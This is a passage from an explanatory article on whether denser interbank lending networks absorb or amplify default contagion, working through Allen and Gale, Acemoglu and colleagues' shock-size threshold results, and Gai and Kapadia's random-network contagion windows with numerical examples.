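# Do denser financial networks absorb or amplify default contagion, and does the answer hold for AI agents?

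## How one bank's default can reach others

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one financial institution to others. It can happen because banks lend to one another. A bank with more cash than its customers currently need lends the surplus to a bank that is short. The lender earns interest, and the borrower avoids selling long-term investments in a hurry. If the borrower cannot pay, the lender takes a loss, and a large enough loss leaves the lender unable to pay its own creditors, some of which are banks too. Economists have disagreed for more than two decades over whether a denser web of loans makes chains of failures less likely, because more lenders share each loss, or more likely, because each loss can reach more banks. The same question now arises for groups of AI agents that rely on one another's outputs, services or payments.

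Trouble can also spread between banks in other ways. When one bank sells assets in a panic, other banks that own the same kinds of assets suffer too, and lenders sometimes refuse to renew loans to a bank they merely suspect is in trouble. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young use two cases from 2008 to show the difference between a cascade of defaults and a run by lenders. The US government rescued the insurer AIG, ostensibly to prevent a cascade of defaults, while the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers set off a run. The argument about density mostly concerns default contagion, in which banks fail because other banks have failed to pay them.

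### A balance sheet and a default

Take a bank, A, with the following balance sheet.

| What bank A owns | | What bank A owes | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assets (mortgages, business loans, bonds) | 80 | Deposits | 76 |
| Interbank claims (money other banks owe A) | 20 | Interbank debts (money A owes other banks) | 20 |
| | | Capital buffer (the difference) | 4 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

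A's capital buffer is the loss it can take before its debts exceed its assets. *Systemic Risk* (Sasidevan and Bertschinger, 2019), a review of network models of banking, calls a bank that has passed that point insolvent. An illiquid bank, by the review's distinction, may well have enough assets to cover its debts but cannot turn those assets into cash in time.

Suppose some of A's business borrowers go bankrupt and its outside assets fall by 10. A first loss like this, from outside the network, is called a shock. A has 90 left and owes 96, so it defaults. Suppose also that A owed its whole interbank debt of 20 to one bank, B, whose balance sheet is the same as A's was before the shock. Whether B survives depends on the recovery rate, which is the share of its claim that B gets back. Modellers set that rate in two main ways.

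The harsher assumption is that B gets nothing. B then loses 20, five times its buffer, and fails. This overstates the long-run loss, since A still has assets worth 90, but it is a defensible description of the days just after a failure, when B needs its money and nobody has yet sold A's assets.

The other way is to pay creditors in proportion to what the debtor has left. Freixas, Parigi and Rochet (1999), in *Systemic Risk, Interbank Relations and Liquidity Provision by the Central Bank*, use the simplest version, in which all creditors rank equally and each unit of debt is worth the bank's total assets divided by its total liabilities. Here that is 90/96, or about 94%. B gets back 18.75, loses 1.25 and survives comfortably.

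However, depositors often rank ahead of other banks, which changes the result. If A's depositors are senior creditors, they take their 76 first and leave 14 for B, a recovery rate of 70%. B loses 6, more than its buffer, and defaults with a shortfall of 2. If B's only creditor is a bank C, C loses 2, which its own buffer of 4 can cover, and the chain stops. Of the original loss of 10, A's owners bear 4, B's bear 4 and C's bear 2. Once A's loss reaches 24, B's claim is worthless and any further loss falls on A's depositors, so a shock of 40 hurts B no more than a shock of 24.

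This arithmetic leaves out loops of loans. A's assets include claims on other banks, and those banks' ability to pay may depend, through such a loop, on whether A pays. Sasidevan and Bertschinger credit Eisenberg and Noe with the standard answer, which is to solve for all the payments at once. Each bank pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has, and the modeller looks for a set of payments that are consistent with one another.

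Dividing A's debt among more lenders helps in this example. With two lenders instead of one, and depositors still senior, each lender loses 3 and both survive. If lenders recover nothing, two are not enough because each loses 10, and it takes six to bring the loss per lender below 4.

A network's density is the share of possible loans that exist. Four banks have twelve possible loans, since each could lend to three others. The average degree, written z, is the mean number of lenders (or, equivalently, of borrowers) per bank. Neither measure accounts for the size of the loans. A bank that adds a lender may be splitting its existing debt into smaller pieces or taking on more debt, and much of the disagreement depends on which of these "a denser network" means.

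### Four banks, three patterns of lending

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) makes the classic case for spreading losses across many banks. Its model economy has four regions, A to D, each of which can stand for a single bank. Every bank takes deposits without knowing how many customers will want their money early. It keeps part of the money in cash and puts the rest into long-term investments, which pay well if held and badly if sold early. In ordinary times, two regions have many early withdrawals whenever the other two have few. Total demand for cash therefore never changes, and the banks can insure one another by placing deposits with each other in advance.

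Three patterns of deposits do this job equally well. In a ring network each bank holds deposits in one neighbour, in a complete network each bank holds equal deposits in all three others, and in the third pattern the banks form two separate pairs. The patterns differ only in a situation nobody planned for, where A has somewhat more early withdrawals than usual and no other region has fewer, so there is no spare cash anywhere. Each bank then cashes in its deposits at the others to avoid selling its long-term investments, but these withdrawals cancel out and A has to cope alone.

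Allen and Gale argue in symbols, but the following numbers meet their conditions. Each bank has 100 in customer deposits, with 50 held in cash and 50 in investments that pay 1.5 per unit if held and 0.3 if sold early. Customers may withdraw early at face value, and normally half do. The rest will wait only if the bank can still pay them at least 50 in total at the end, so the bank must keep 33.3 of its investments and can sell the other 16.7 for 5 in cash. That 5 is the bank's buffer in this model, meaning the cash it can raise without provoking a run, which differs slightly from capital.

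Now 57 of A's customers want their money early, not 50. A needs 7 more in cash but can raise at most 6.4, so all its customers run and it has to sell everything.

In the ring, bank D has deposited 25 with A. A collects 50 in cash, 15 from the sale and 25 from its own deposit at B, which makes 90 against debts of 125. No creditor is senior, so each recovers 72% of what it is owed. D loses 7, which exceeds its buffer of 5, and fails. D's fire sale adds to the damage, so C, which had deposits in D, loses 8.4, and B, which had deposits in C, loses 8.7. All four banks fail. Losses shrank along the chain in the earlier example, but here they grow because each failing bank sells its long-term investments at 30% of face value.

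In the complete network, each bank has placed 12.5 with each of the others. A's creditors recover about 75 per 100, and B, C and D lose 3.2 each. Each bank has more money at other banks than in the ring (37.5 against 25), and A passes on a larger total loss, about 9.5 against 7. But three banks' buffers absorb that loss at once, so only A fails. Allen and Gale describe the ring's weakness as a free-rider problem, in which distant banks refuse to sell any of their investments until the crisis reaches them, by which time it has grown. When every bank has direct claims on every other, none can avoid taking a share of the loss.

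With two pairs, A brings down B, but C and D are unaffected. The pairs and the ring have the same density (four of twelve possible loans) and the same average degree (z = 1), yet two banks fail in the pairs and four in the ring. Allen and Gale point out that the size of the crisis does not change steadily with completeness. They also note that larger cross-deposits make contagion worse. Even in the complete network, if each bank had placed 30 with each of the others, B, C and D would each have lost 5.5 and failed along with A. A small exposure to any one failure protects the banks, and complete lending provides this only while the individual deposits stay small.

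Freixas and colleagues compare similar patterns, a "credit chain" and "diversified lending", and get a less clear-cut result. Customers in their model may have to spend their money in another bank's town, so the banks grant each other credit lines. When the authorities close a failed bank, customers who had meant to spend there withdraw early from their own banks, which must sell investments at a loss. The damage therefore spreads through withdrawals rather than unpaid claims. Those customers all belong to one bank in a chain, but are spread across every other bank under diversified lending. With enough banks, a system with diversified lending is always stable, whereas adding banks to a chain does not make it more stable.

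The ranking reverses if the failed bank stays open. In a three-bank example from Freixas and colleagues, every customer spends away from home, one bank's investments return nothing, and the other two banks' investments return 100 each. Under diversified lending, the failed bank's customers end up with 40 and the other banks' customers with 80. In the chain, the failed bank's customers get 43 and the other two banks' customers get 71 and 86. Because the chain shifts slightly more of the loss away from the failed bank, its customers have less reason to run, a property the paper calls resiliency. But one neighbour does markedly worse, and a bank that ought to close may stay open.

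### Links as routes for infection

A competing view is that loans between banks can spread failure. Vivier-Lirimont (2006), in *Réseau interbancaire et crise de liquidité*, concluded that relations between banks can turn a small, isolated shortage of cash into a major banking crisis. In his thesis, *Risks and fragilities in interbank networks* (2006), the speed of the spread and the number of failures depend on how far apart the banks are in the network and how well connected it is. Later writers usually cite him for the claim that the whole system is more likely to collapse when each bank has more counterparties.

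*Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, by Blume, Easley and colleagues, describes a dilemma that applies to banks, epidemics and covert organisations that fear discovery. A member gains from each direct link, but each link also exposes it to failures that started several steps away. Their 2011 work models contagion much like an epidemic. Each member draws a threshold at random and fails once that many of its neighbours have failed; those who draw zero fail at the start. *Network Effects on Robustness of Dynamic Systems* (2019) describes how an extra link can do harm in such a model. Suppose that bank U can survive one failed neighbour but not two, and that its neighbours V and W are also linked to each other. V fails on its own. W, which cannot survive even one failed neighbour, fails next, and U then fails because it has lost both. If V and W had not been linked, U would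 have survived.

Threshold models give a different result from Allen and Gale's because they make a different assumption about how a new link affects a bank's existing ones. In a threshold model, a failed neighbour counts as one failure however many neighbours a bank has, whereas in Allen and Gale's four-bank example, more neighbours mean a smaller stake in each. If each counterparty has an independent 1% chance of defaulting and a single default is enough to make a bank fail, the bank's risk is about 5% with five counterparties and about 18% with twenty. If the bank instead divides a fixed sum among the twenty, one default costs it a twentieth of that sum, and it may take four or five at once to do serious harm. Real banks are somewhere between these cases, since they diversify but also tend to lend more in total when they have more partners.

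### Haldane's conjecture

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, proposed a way to reconcile the two views. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech given in April 2009, seven months after Lehman's bankruptcy, Haldane (2009) suggested that "within a certain range, connections serve as a shock-absorber", and that beyond this range they amplify losses. He said the system then flips from a "mutual insurance device" to a "mutual incendiary device". He borrowed the term robust-yet-fragile from other network sciences for systems that are calm for long periods and then prone to very wide collapse.

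Recent history seemed to fit Haldane's idea of a tipping point. Between 1997 and 2007 the financial system withstood oil-price shocks, wars and the dotcom crash, and then a modest amount of bad mortgage lending brought it close to ruin. Haldane also presented data on cross-border holdings among 18 countries, which showed that the links had grown roughly sixfold between 1985 and 2005. These data establish that the network became denser before the crisis, but not that density caused it. His explanation of why the tipping point exists rests largely on analogies with rainforests, epidemics and power grids.

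Haldane's speech also does not make clear whether the "range" refers to the number of connections or the size of the shock. Some passages suggest that a network can become too dense. Others suggest that a shock can be too large, though Haldane says the system faced "a big shock" and shortly afterwards calls the sub-prime crisis "rather modest" by global standards. A limit on density would call for different remedies than a limit on shock size. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi prove a theorem that interprets the conjecture in terms of shock size.

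## Proofs on idealised networks: small shocks against large ones

To isolate the effect of who lends to whom, Acemoglu and colleagues make the banks identical in every other respect. Each of n banks owes other banks a total of y and is owed the same amount by them. Each also owes v to senior creditors, such as depositors, employees and the tax authority. Its investment project normally returns a, which is a little more than v. When every bank pays, interbank debts and claims cancel out, leaving each bank with a − v to spare, which is its capital buffer in this model.

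A shock then cuts one bank's return from a to a − ε, which by assumption is less than v, the amount it owes senior creditors. That bank fails in any network, because it owes other banks y and can collect at most y from them, which leaves nothing to make up the shortfall. How many other banks fail with it depends on the network.

Every bank pays by the same rule. Senior creditors come first, and whatever remains goes to the creditor banks in proportion to their claims, up to the total of y. If x is the amount a bank pays to other banks and z is the return on its project, then

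x = min(y, z + receipts from other banks − v), or 0 if that is negative.

Acemoglu and colleagues solve for all the payments at once, as Eisenberg and Noe do. They prove that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that it is unique except when the system's funds exactly equal the senior claims.

A default reduces total output because the bank's project, if left alone, would pay a further A at a later date. Banks cannot borrow against that return, and a bank that cannot pay its debts has to abandon its project, recovering nothing from it in the basic version of the model. Total output is therefore na − ε, plus A for each surviving bank. The initial loss of ε is the same whoever bears it, so total output differs between networks only through the number of defaults. Acemoglu and colleagues compare networks on the average number of defaults across all the banks the shock might hit, which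 they call stability, and on the worst case, which they call resilience.

### Where the threshold comes from

Add up the accounts of all n banks. Payments between banks cancel, which leaves na − ε coming in and nv due to senior creditors. If every bank had defaulted, each would have had no more coming in than it paid out and owed to its senior creditors, so na − ε could not exceed nv. That is impossible if ε is less than n(a − v), so at least one bank survives. If ε is greater than n(a − v), the system does not have enough money for all its senior creditors, and some of them must take a loss. The threshold is therefore

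ε* = n(a − v),

the spare funds of the whole system.

The theorem also requires large interbank debts, with y above y* = (n − 1)(a − v). At worst, the shocked bank pays the others none of the y it owes them. Those n − 1 banks together have (n − 1)(a − v) to spare, so they could absorb even that loss if y were below y*.

### Five banks and two shocks

In this example, five banks each have a = 10, v = 9 and y = 10. Each has 1 to spare, so ε* is 5, and y is well above y*, which is 4. The table compares three networks when a shock of either 4.5 or 8 hits bank 1. In the split network, banks 1 and 2 deal only with each other, and banks 3, 4 and 5 form a separate group.

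| Shock | Network | Defaults | Loss borne by banks' spare funds | Loss borne by senior creditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Complete | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4.5 | Ring | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4.5 | Pair and trio | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | Complete | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | Ring | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | Pair and trio | 2 | 2 | 6 |

After the shock of 4.5, bank 1's project returns 5.5. In the complete network it also collects 10 from the other four banks. It pays 9 to its senior creditors, which leaves 6.5 towards the 10 it owes the other banks. The shortfall of 3.5 costs each of them 0.875, which is less than the 1 each can spare, so they all survive.

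In the ring, bank 2 takes the whole shortfall. It receives 6.5, adds its spare 1 and pays 7.5 to bank 3, which pays 8.5 to bank 4, which pays 9.5 to bank 5. Only bank 5 can pay its 10 in full. Four banks fail, compared with one in the complete network for the same loss.

In the split network, only bank 2 can help bank 1. Bank 1 cannot cover its senior creditors, so it pays bank 2 nothing. Bank 2 is left with 1 to pay towards its debt of 10 and fails too. Bank 1's senior creditors lose 2.5, and the trio loses nothing.

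A shock of 8 is more than all five banks combined can spare. In the complete network, bank 1 pays none of its debts, which costs every other bank 2.5. Those banks all fail and then underpay one another, until each is paying 4 on debts of 10. In the ring, bank 1 again pays nothing and banks 2 to 5 pay 1, 2, 3 and 4, so all five fail there too. The split network still has two failures, because bank 2 was already paying as little as it could.

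The last two columns of the table show how Acemoglu and colleagues explain the reversal. In their model, the other banks' spare funds and the claims of the shocked bank's senior creditors can absorb a loss. According to their 2013 slides, the complete network uses spare funds the most and senior creditors the least of any network. That is ideal while the spare funds are sufficient, but when they are not, every bank contributes all it has and still fails. Weakly connected networks leave most of the spare funds untouched and push the loss onto senior creditors instead.

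Separation therefore moves more of the loss to depositors without reducing it. Depositors lose 6 in the split network and 3 in the complete one, but separation saves three projects worth A each. The model treats this as a clear gain because it adds up everyone's money regardless of who holds it. A government that insures deposits might not consider it a gain.

Separation also leads to more defaults when shocks are small. If the shock hits one of the trio, all three members fail, whether the shock is 4.5 or 8. Averaged over which of the five banks is hit, the split network has 2.6 defaults at either shock size, whereas the complete network has one after the small shock and five after the large one. Counting defaults alone, the split network is better in this example only if more than 40% of shocks are large.

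### Below the threshold

Acemoglu and colleagues' Proposition 4 generalises the top half of the table. When ε is below ε* and y is above y*, the complete network is the most stable and resilient of all regular networks (those in which all banks have equal interbank claims and debts), and the ring is the least. Allen and Gale found the same ranking in their four-bank example, but the proposition covers any number of banks.

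The ring comes last because its banks absorb the loss one at a time, each failing before the next begins to lose money. A bank defaults only after using up its spare funds, a − v, and the failed banks together can't absorb more than the whole loss, so there must be fewer than ε/(a − v) defaults. A shock of 4.5 allows at most four, and the ring reaches that maximum. In the complete network, creditors each give up part of their spare funds and stay in business.

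Proposition 4 also covers blends of the ring and the complete network, in which each bank owes a share of its debt to its ring neighbour and spreads the rest equally over all the other banks. The number of defaults never rises as the evenly spread share grows. In the five-bank example with a shock of 4.5, the formula in the proof gives four defaults until the evenly spread share reaches about 32%, three until 68% and two until 95%. Bank 1 fails alone only above 95%, so a fairly small concentration of debt on one neighbour is enough to bring that neighbour down.

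Even when a shock is below the threshold, spreading debt more evenly is not always safer. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a circle of banks in which each owes money to both its neighbours. Suppose there are six such banks, each with 1 to spare and debts of 10, and a shock of 3.3 hits bank 1. The threshold is 6, so the shock is small. If every bank owes 5 to each neighbour, banks 1, 2 and 6 all fail, with banks 2 and 6 each falling short by only 0.3. If the banks instead pair off, so that each owes 7 to its partner and 3 to its other neighbour, bank 1's partner, bank 2, still fails, but bank 6 loses 0.94 and survives because more of the loss falls on bank 2. According to Acemoglu and colleagues' Proposition 5, spreading the debts that failing banks owe to surviving ones more evenly never adds a failure, provided that the shocked bank can still pay its senior creditors.

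The same problem occurs in networks of intermediate density. Calice, Sala and Tantari (2020), in *Contingent Convertible Bonds in Financial Networks*, study bonds that turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble. They first re-derive the results for the ring and the complete network without such bonds. They then simulate 50 banks, each with a surplus of 1, in random networks where every bank has the same number of creditors, from 2 to 40, and average the results over ten networks for each number. Denser networks withstand larger shocks before contagion starts, but the number of failures then jumps because all the shocked bank's creditors fail together. Past that point, a denser network can do worse than a sparser one.

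Defaults jump once the shock ε exceeds c + 1, where c is the shocked bank's number of creditors. If everyone else is paying in full, each creditor loses (ε − 1)/c, which is then more than its spare funds of 1. With ten creditors, contagion starts when the shock passes 11. At 11.5, all ten creditors fail along with the shocked bank. A shock of that size can cause at most eleven defaults in any network, so a network with ten links per bank does as badly as the ring, even though the shock is less than a quarter of ε*. With twenty creditors, each would lose about half its spare funds and only the shocked bank would fail.

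Proposition 4 identifies the best and worst networks below the threshold but does not rank the networks in between by density. A regulator who knows only that one real network has more links than another therefore cannot use the proposition to tell which is safer, even if the shock is certain to be small.

### Above the threshold

When ε exceeds ε* and y exceeds y*, every bank defaults in both the ring and the complete network. According to Proposition 6, any network with a sufficiently weak connection between two groups of banks does strictly better than either. Acemoglu and colleagues call a network δ-connected if its banks can be split into two groups so that no bank owes any bank in the other group more than δy. Their proof works for any δ below (a − v)/(ny), which is 2% in the five-bank example. Below that limit, a bank's total claims on the other group are less than its spare funds,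 so it survives even if none of those banks pays anything.

The proof's condition is stricter than it needs to be, as the five banks show. If each bank in the pair owes 0.2 to each bank in the trio, and vice versa, while every bank's total interbank debt stays at 10, a shock of 8 to bank 1 causes each member of the trio to lose 0.37 and survive. If the cross-debts are 0.6 instead, the same shock causes each member of the trio to lose a little over 1 and all five banks fail, even though claims on the pair are only 12% of a trio bank's total interbank claims.

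Acemoglu and colleagues measure this kind of connection with what they call harmonic distance. The distance from bank i to the shocked bank j is

mᵢⱼ = 1 + Σₖ (yᵢₖ/y) mₖⱼ,

where yᵢₖ is what bank k owes to bank i, and the sum runs over all of i's debtors except j itself. In words, a bank's distance from the shock is one more than the average distance of its debtors, weighted by how much each owes it, with the shocked bank's own distance set at zero. The number has a simple interpretation as a random walk. Start at bank i, move to one of its debtors with a probability proportional to the size of the debt, and repeat. The harmonic distance is the average number of moves before the walk arrives at j.

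The formula has the same form as the payment rule. Suppose the shocked bank pays nothing and all the others default. Each of them then pays out its spare funds plus a weighted average of what its debtors pay, so its total payment is (a − v) times its harmonic distance. If that product is less than y, the bank defaults, as assumed. The critical distance is therefore m* = y/(a − v). By Proposition 8, whenever the shocked bank cannot pay its senior creditors, every bank closer than m* defaults, and all the banks default only if all of them are closer than m*.

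In the five-bank example, m* is 10. In the complete network every bank is at distance 4 from the shock, and in the ring the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which match the payments in the earlier calculation. With cross-debts of 0.2 between the pair and the trio, the trio's distance is about 26. With cross-debts of 0.6, it falls to 9.7, below m*, and the trio fails.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove in their appendix that the longest distance between any two banks is smallest in the complete network, which is what matters for whether every bank fails. They also write that the distance between any two banks is smallest there, but this is not true of every pair. Neighbours in a ring are 1 apart, compared with 4 in the complete network.

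Harmonic distance also identifies the bank that would do the most damage, which is the one the others are closest to. In networks where debts are mutual and equal, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a large shock to one of the most dangerous banks sets off a long chain of defaults, but that these banks are relatively safe when the shock hits another bank.

To connect this to density, they define a bottleneck parameter, which measures how thin the connection between two parts of a network is at its thinnest. It is zero if the network splits into separate groups and highest, at 1/(n − 1), in the complete network. For networks of mutual, equal debts, they prove that after a large shock all the banks default if the parameter is above some upper value, and at least one survives if it is below some lower value. The result doesn't determine what happens between the two values, and the gap can be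 wide. For a complete network of five banks, the bounds in the proof put the longest harmonic distance between 0.4 and 51, when it is actually 4. The direction of the effect is well established for idealised networks, but the bounds are too loose to locate the threshold for a particular network.

### A transition in the size of the shock

In the theorem, Haldane's tipping point is a threshold in the size of the shock. When the five banks form a complete network, increasing the shock from 4.9 to 5.1 raises the number of defaults from one to five. Below ε*, at least one bank survives however dense the network is. Above ε*, the bottleneck result applies, so every bank fails if the connections are thick enough, and at least one survives if they are thin enough.

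Earlier wording by Acemoglu and colleagues helps explain why readers have looked for the transition in density rather than in shock size. Their working paper of January 2013 described a phase transition "as interbank connections increase", and the abstract of their December 2013 draft has nearly the same wording. The published abstract of 2015 replaces it with a statement about the magnitude of the shocks, which fits the propositions better.

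Having fewer links does not by itself protect a network against large shocks. The ring has only five of the twenty possible loans between five banks, and it fails as completely as the network that has all twenty. If the trio is arranged as a small ring, the split network also has five loans, yet it limits the damage to two or three banks. The other banks are protected by a gap in the network that losses cannot cross. Cutting links at random from a dense network would not reliably create such a gap, and it would give up the protection against small shocks.

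Above the threshold, making the shocked bank's debts to the others more even never reduces the number of defaults and may increase it (Proposition 7). Regulators in the United States now limit how much a financial firm can have at stake with any one counterparty. These limits are meant to spread losses, but Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that they may backfire if the shock is large.

### The amount of debt

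That warning depends on how total lending changes. By Proposition 3, scaling up every interbank debt by the same factor, with the pattern of lending unchanged, can only make a network more fragile. This is because y limits how much of its loss the shocked bank can pass to other banks. The smaller y is, the sooner the rest falls on senior creditors.

Reducing y from 10 to 2.5 in the five-bank example puts it below y*. After the shock of 8, bank 1 still pays nothing to the other banks. In the complete network, each of them loses only 0.625, so they all survive. In the ring, banks 2 and 3 also fail before the loss runs out, so three banks default in total. The complete network now does much better than the ring against a shock that brought down all five banks when debts were larger.

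Calice and colleagues generalise this. If y is below y*, contagion spreads more widely in the ring than in the complete network however large the shock, except that nothing spreads in either when y is less than a single bank's spare funds. A dense network therefore amplifies contagion only when the shock is too large for the system and the debts are also too large for the banks.

The condition on debts, y > y*, is demanding because in the complete network it requires each bank's claim on every individual counterparty to exceed the bank's entire buffer. Calice and colleagues meet it in their simulation by giving each bank interbank debts of 75 and senior debts of 20. An exposure limit that kept every claim below the lender's buffer would rule out contagion from one failure. Looser limits could backfire by leading banks to divide the same total debt among more lenders while leaving each claim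 larger than the buffer.

### How large is a large shock?

The threshold, n(a − v), grows with the number of banks, since every additional bank brings its own spare funds. The size of the shock, ε, is limited, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a project's return is never negative, which keeps ε below a. One shock can therefore exceed the threshold only if n(a − v) is less than a. With a = 10 and v = 9, this is possible with at most nine banks, so in a larger network no shock to a single bank is large in the theorem's sense.

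In the simulation by Calice and colleagues, fifty banks have 1 to spare each, so the threshold for a large shock is 50. A bank's project normally returns 21, so a shock can exceed the threshold only if the return falls below −29. The simulation allows this, but the original model doesn't. If returns have to stay positive, a single shock never causes contagion in their complete network or in their networks with 30 or 40 creditors per bank.

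When shocks of size ε hit p banks at once, the threshold for the large-shock regime falls to n(a − v)/p per shock (Proposition 9). At that threshold, the total loss equals the banks' total spare funds. In the five-bank example, the threshold for two shocks is 2.5, so two shocks of 3 cause every bank in the complete network to default, whereas a single shock of 3 causes one default. For banks with a = 10 and v = 9, the total loss can exceed the system's spare funds only if shocks hit more than a tenth of the banks.

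Proposition 9 also includes a case in which fewer banks can fail in the ring than in the complete network. Suppose y is again 2.5 and two of the five banks each suffer a shock of 8. In the complete network, the other three lose 1.25 each, and all five banks fail. In the ring, if the two shocked banks are neighbours, one owes money to the other, which is already unable to pay its depositors, so part of the loss is not passed on and one bank survives. If they are not neighbours, all five fail. The ring has this advantage only for a middle range of debts, between 2 and 3 in this example.

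A shock can also pass the threshold when banks differ in size. Acemoglu and colleagues scale all of a bank's assets and liabilities with its size, and find that a large bank needs a smaller proportional loss than a small one before its senior creditors lose money. With the same a and v, the losses from one bank's failure can exceed everybody's spare funds only if that bank makes up more than a tenth of the system. In this theory, then, dense networks are fragile mainly when a very large bank fails or when many banks suffer losses at the same time. In the second case, the loss is already spread across the system before any contagion begins.

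The transition is abrupt partly because the model assumes that an abandoned project is worth nothing. If a bank can sell its project piece by piece, there are two thresholds instead of one (Proposition 10). Suppose a whole project sells for 0.5 in the five-bank example. The complete network is the best up to a shock of 5.5, which is the system's spare funds plus what the shocked bank gets by selling everything. Above 7.5, when all five banks have sold everything, it is as bad as the ring. Between these thresholds, the other banks in the complete network sell parts of their projects to avoid default, and the complete network still does better than the ring. Weakly connected networks start to do better than the complete network somewhere in this range, by a shock of 6 at the latest. If banks can only sell a project whole, the transition is abrupt again.

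### Why the pattern of debts matters at all

In an economy where interactions are linear, the ring is as stable as any other regular network, including the complete one. As an example, Acemoglu and colleagues point to earlier work on supply networks, by Acemoglu and others, in which an industry passes its gains and losses on to its customers in fixed proportions. Every unit of gain or loss travels on in full, so gains and losses cancel in the total whatever route they take.

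Debt payments are not linear in the debtor's returns, because a creditor never receives more than it is owed. A bank therefore passes on its shortfall but keeps any surplus after paying its debts. If bank 1 in the five-bank ring again loses 4.5 but bank 3 gains 4.5, the system's total return is the normal 50. Bank 3 can now absorb every loss that reaches it, so banks 4 and 5 are safe, but banks 1 and 2 still fail because bank 3 does not have to share its gain. In the complete network only bank 1 fails, because its loss is spread across four banks that can absorb it.

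This also matters for how regulators identify dangerous banks. Many empirical studies rank banks with standard centrality measures such as eigenvector centrality, which gives a bank a high score if it has strong links to other high-scoring banks. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that these measures suit linear interactions and can mislead where debts are involved, and they propose harmonic distance instead. Their argument depends on the assumption that unsecured debt is the main link between institutions. They note that fire sales and the refusal to renew loans spread trouble by other routes, and that how network structure affects these routes is an open question.

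## Random-network calculations: how likely and how wide contagion is

The five-bank examples depend on knowing exactly who owes what to whom, which regulators rarely do. Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (not the Glasserman and Young paper of the same title), treat the loans as random and look for results that hold across a class of networks. They also separate the probability that a single bank's failure sets off a wide wave of defaults from the extent of the wave once it has started, which most earlier work had treated as one. A denser network can lower the probability and raise the extent.

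The Bank of England issued a revised version in March 2010, and the journal article appeared that August in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*. The simulation results below come from the 2008 text. Gai and Kapadia's *A Network Model of Super-Systemic Crises* (2009) repeats the main simulations with the same settings.

### Vulnerable banks and safe banks

In the benchmark case, every bank has the same balance sheet as bank A in the opening example, with outside assets of 80, interbank claims of 20 and a capital buffer of 4. Each bank divides its 20 of interbank claims equally among its debtors, however many it has. Creditors recover nothing from a bank that defaults.

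A bank with j debtors therefore loses 20/j when one of them defaults. With four debtors it loses 5 and fails, and with six it loses 3.3 and survives. Gai and Kapadia call a bank vulnerable if the default of a single debtor is enough to bring it down, and safe otherwise. A bank is vulnerable if

capital buffer / interbank claims < 1/j,

which in the benchmark means that it has four debtors or fewer. A safe bank can still fail if several of its debtors default. In the benchmark, any bank fails once more than a fifth of its debtors have failed.

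This is a threshold model like Blume and colleagues', but the threshold is a share of a bank's debtors rather than a fixed number. According to the review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), it has the same structure as Duncan Watts's 2002 general model of cascades, except that loans have a direction. Because a bank's total lending is fixed, adding a debtor shrinks its claim on each one but also adds a route for failures to reach it, whereas disease models usually include only the added route.

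### When a chain of failures keeps going

When a bank fails, its unpaid debts cause losses for its creditors. A safe creditor survives and passes on no losses, but a vulnerable one fails too and leaves its own debts unpaid. Failures can spread through a large network only if each unpaid debt leads, on average, to more than one further unpaid debt.

To work out that average, let pⱼₖ be the share of banks that have j debtors and k creditors, and let vⱼ be the probability that a bank with j debtors is vulnerable. A debt picked at random is more likely to lead to a bank with many debtors, because a bank with six debtors is the creditor on six loans and a bank with one debtor is the creditor on only one. The chance of arriving at a bank with j debtors and k creditors is therefore j·pⱼₖ/z, where z is the average degree. That bank fails with probability vⱼ and then leaves k debts unpaid. Adding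 up over all types of bank, the average reaches exactly one when

Σ j·k·vⱼ·pⱼₖ = z.

Gai and Kapadia derive this condition with generating functions, a standard tool for adding up random quantities. A generating function is a power series whose coefficients are probabilities, so the coefficient of y³, for example, is the probability that a chain contains three banks. Multiplying two of these series gives the probabilities for the combined size of two independent chains. The chain that starts from one unpaid debt contains either no banks, because the creditor is safe, or the creditor plus one new chain for each of the creditor's own debts. Written with generating functions, this rule becomes an equation with the same unknown series on both sides. The equation rarely has a neat solution, but it gives a formula for the average chain size, which grows without limit as the sum approaches z.

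Gai and Kapadia call this point a phase transition. Past it, the network contains a "giant" cluster, a connected group of vulnerable banks that makes up a fixed share of the system however large the system is. Hurd and Gleeson's *A framework for analyzing contagion in banking networks* (2011) compares a condition of this type to the basic reproduction number in epidemiology, the average number of people one infected person infects.

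As z rises, banks have more loans, so the j·k part of the sum grows. But banks also have more debtors, so fewer of them are vulnerable and vⱼ falls. The average number of further unpaid debts therefore starts near zero in a sparse network, rises to a peak and falls back towards zero. If the peak is above one, the average passes one twice, and contagion is possible only for values of z between those two points, the contagion window. Chains die out below the window because banks have too few loans, and above it because too few banks are vulnerable. If the peak is below one, the equation has no solution and a single failure cannot spread widely at any density.

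### The window in numbers

In a Poisson network, the simplest random network, every possible loan exists with the same probability, independently of the others. A bank that is owed an unpaid debt then has that debtor plus a random number of others, z on average. In the benchmark, the bank is vulnerable if it has at most three other debtors. The average number of further unpaid debts per unpaid debt is therefore z times the probability of having at most three other debtors. This average is 1.94 at z = 3 and 0.34 at z = 8.

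The table gives the windows for several buffers, with interbank claims still at 20. These figures come from solving the condition for an infinite Poisson network, not from Gai and Kapadia's papers.

| Capital buffer | Banks that are vulnerable | Contagion window (average degree z) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 6 debtors | 1.0 to 9.1 |
| 3.5 | Up to 5 debtors | 1.0 to 7.5 |
| 4 | Up to 4 debtors | 1.0 to 5.8 |
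| 5 | Up to 3 debtors | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| 7 | Up to 2 debtors | None |

Capital has a large effect on the upper end of the window but hardly any on the lower end, which depends on whether there are enough loans to connect the banks. Once the buffer reaches a third of interbank claims (6.7 here), there is no window.

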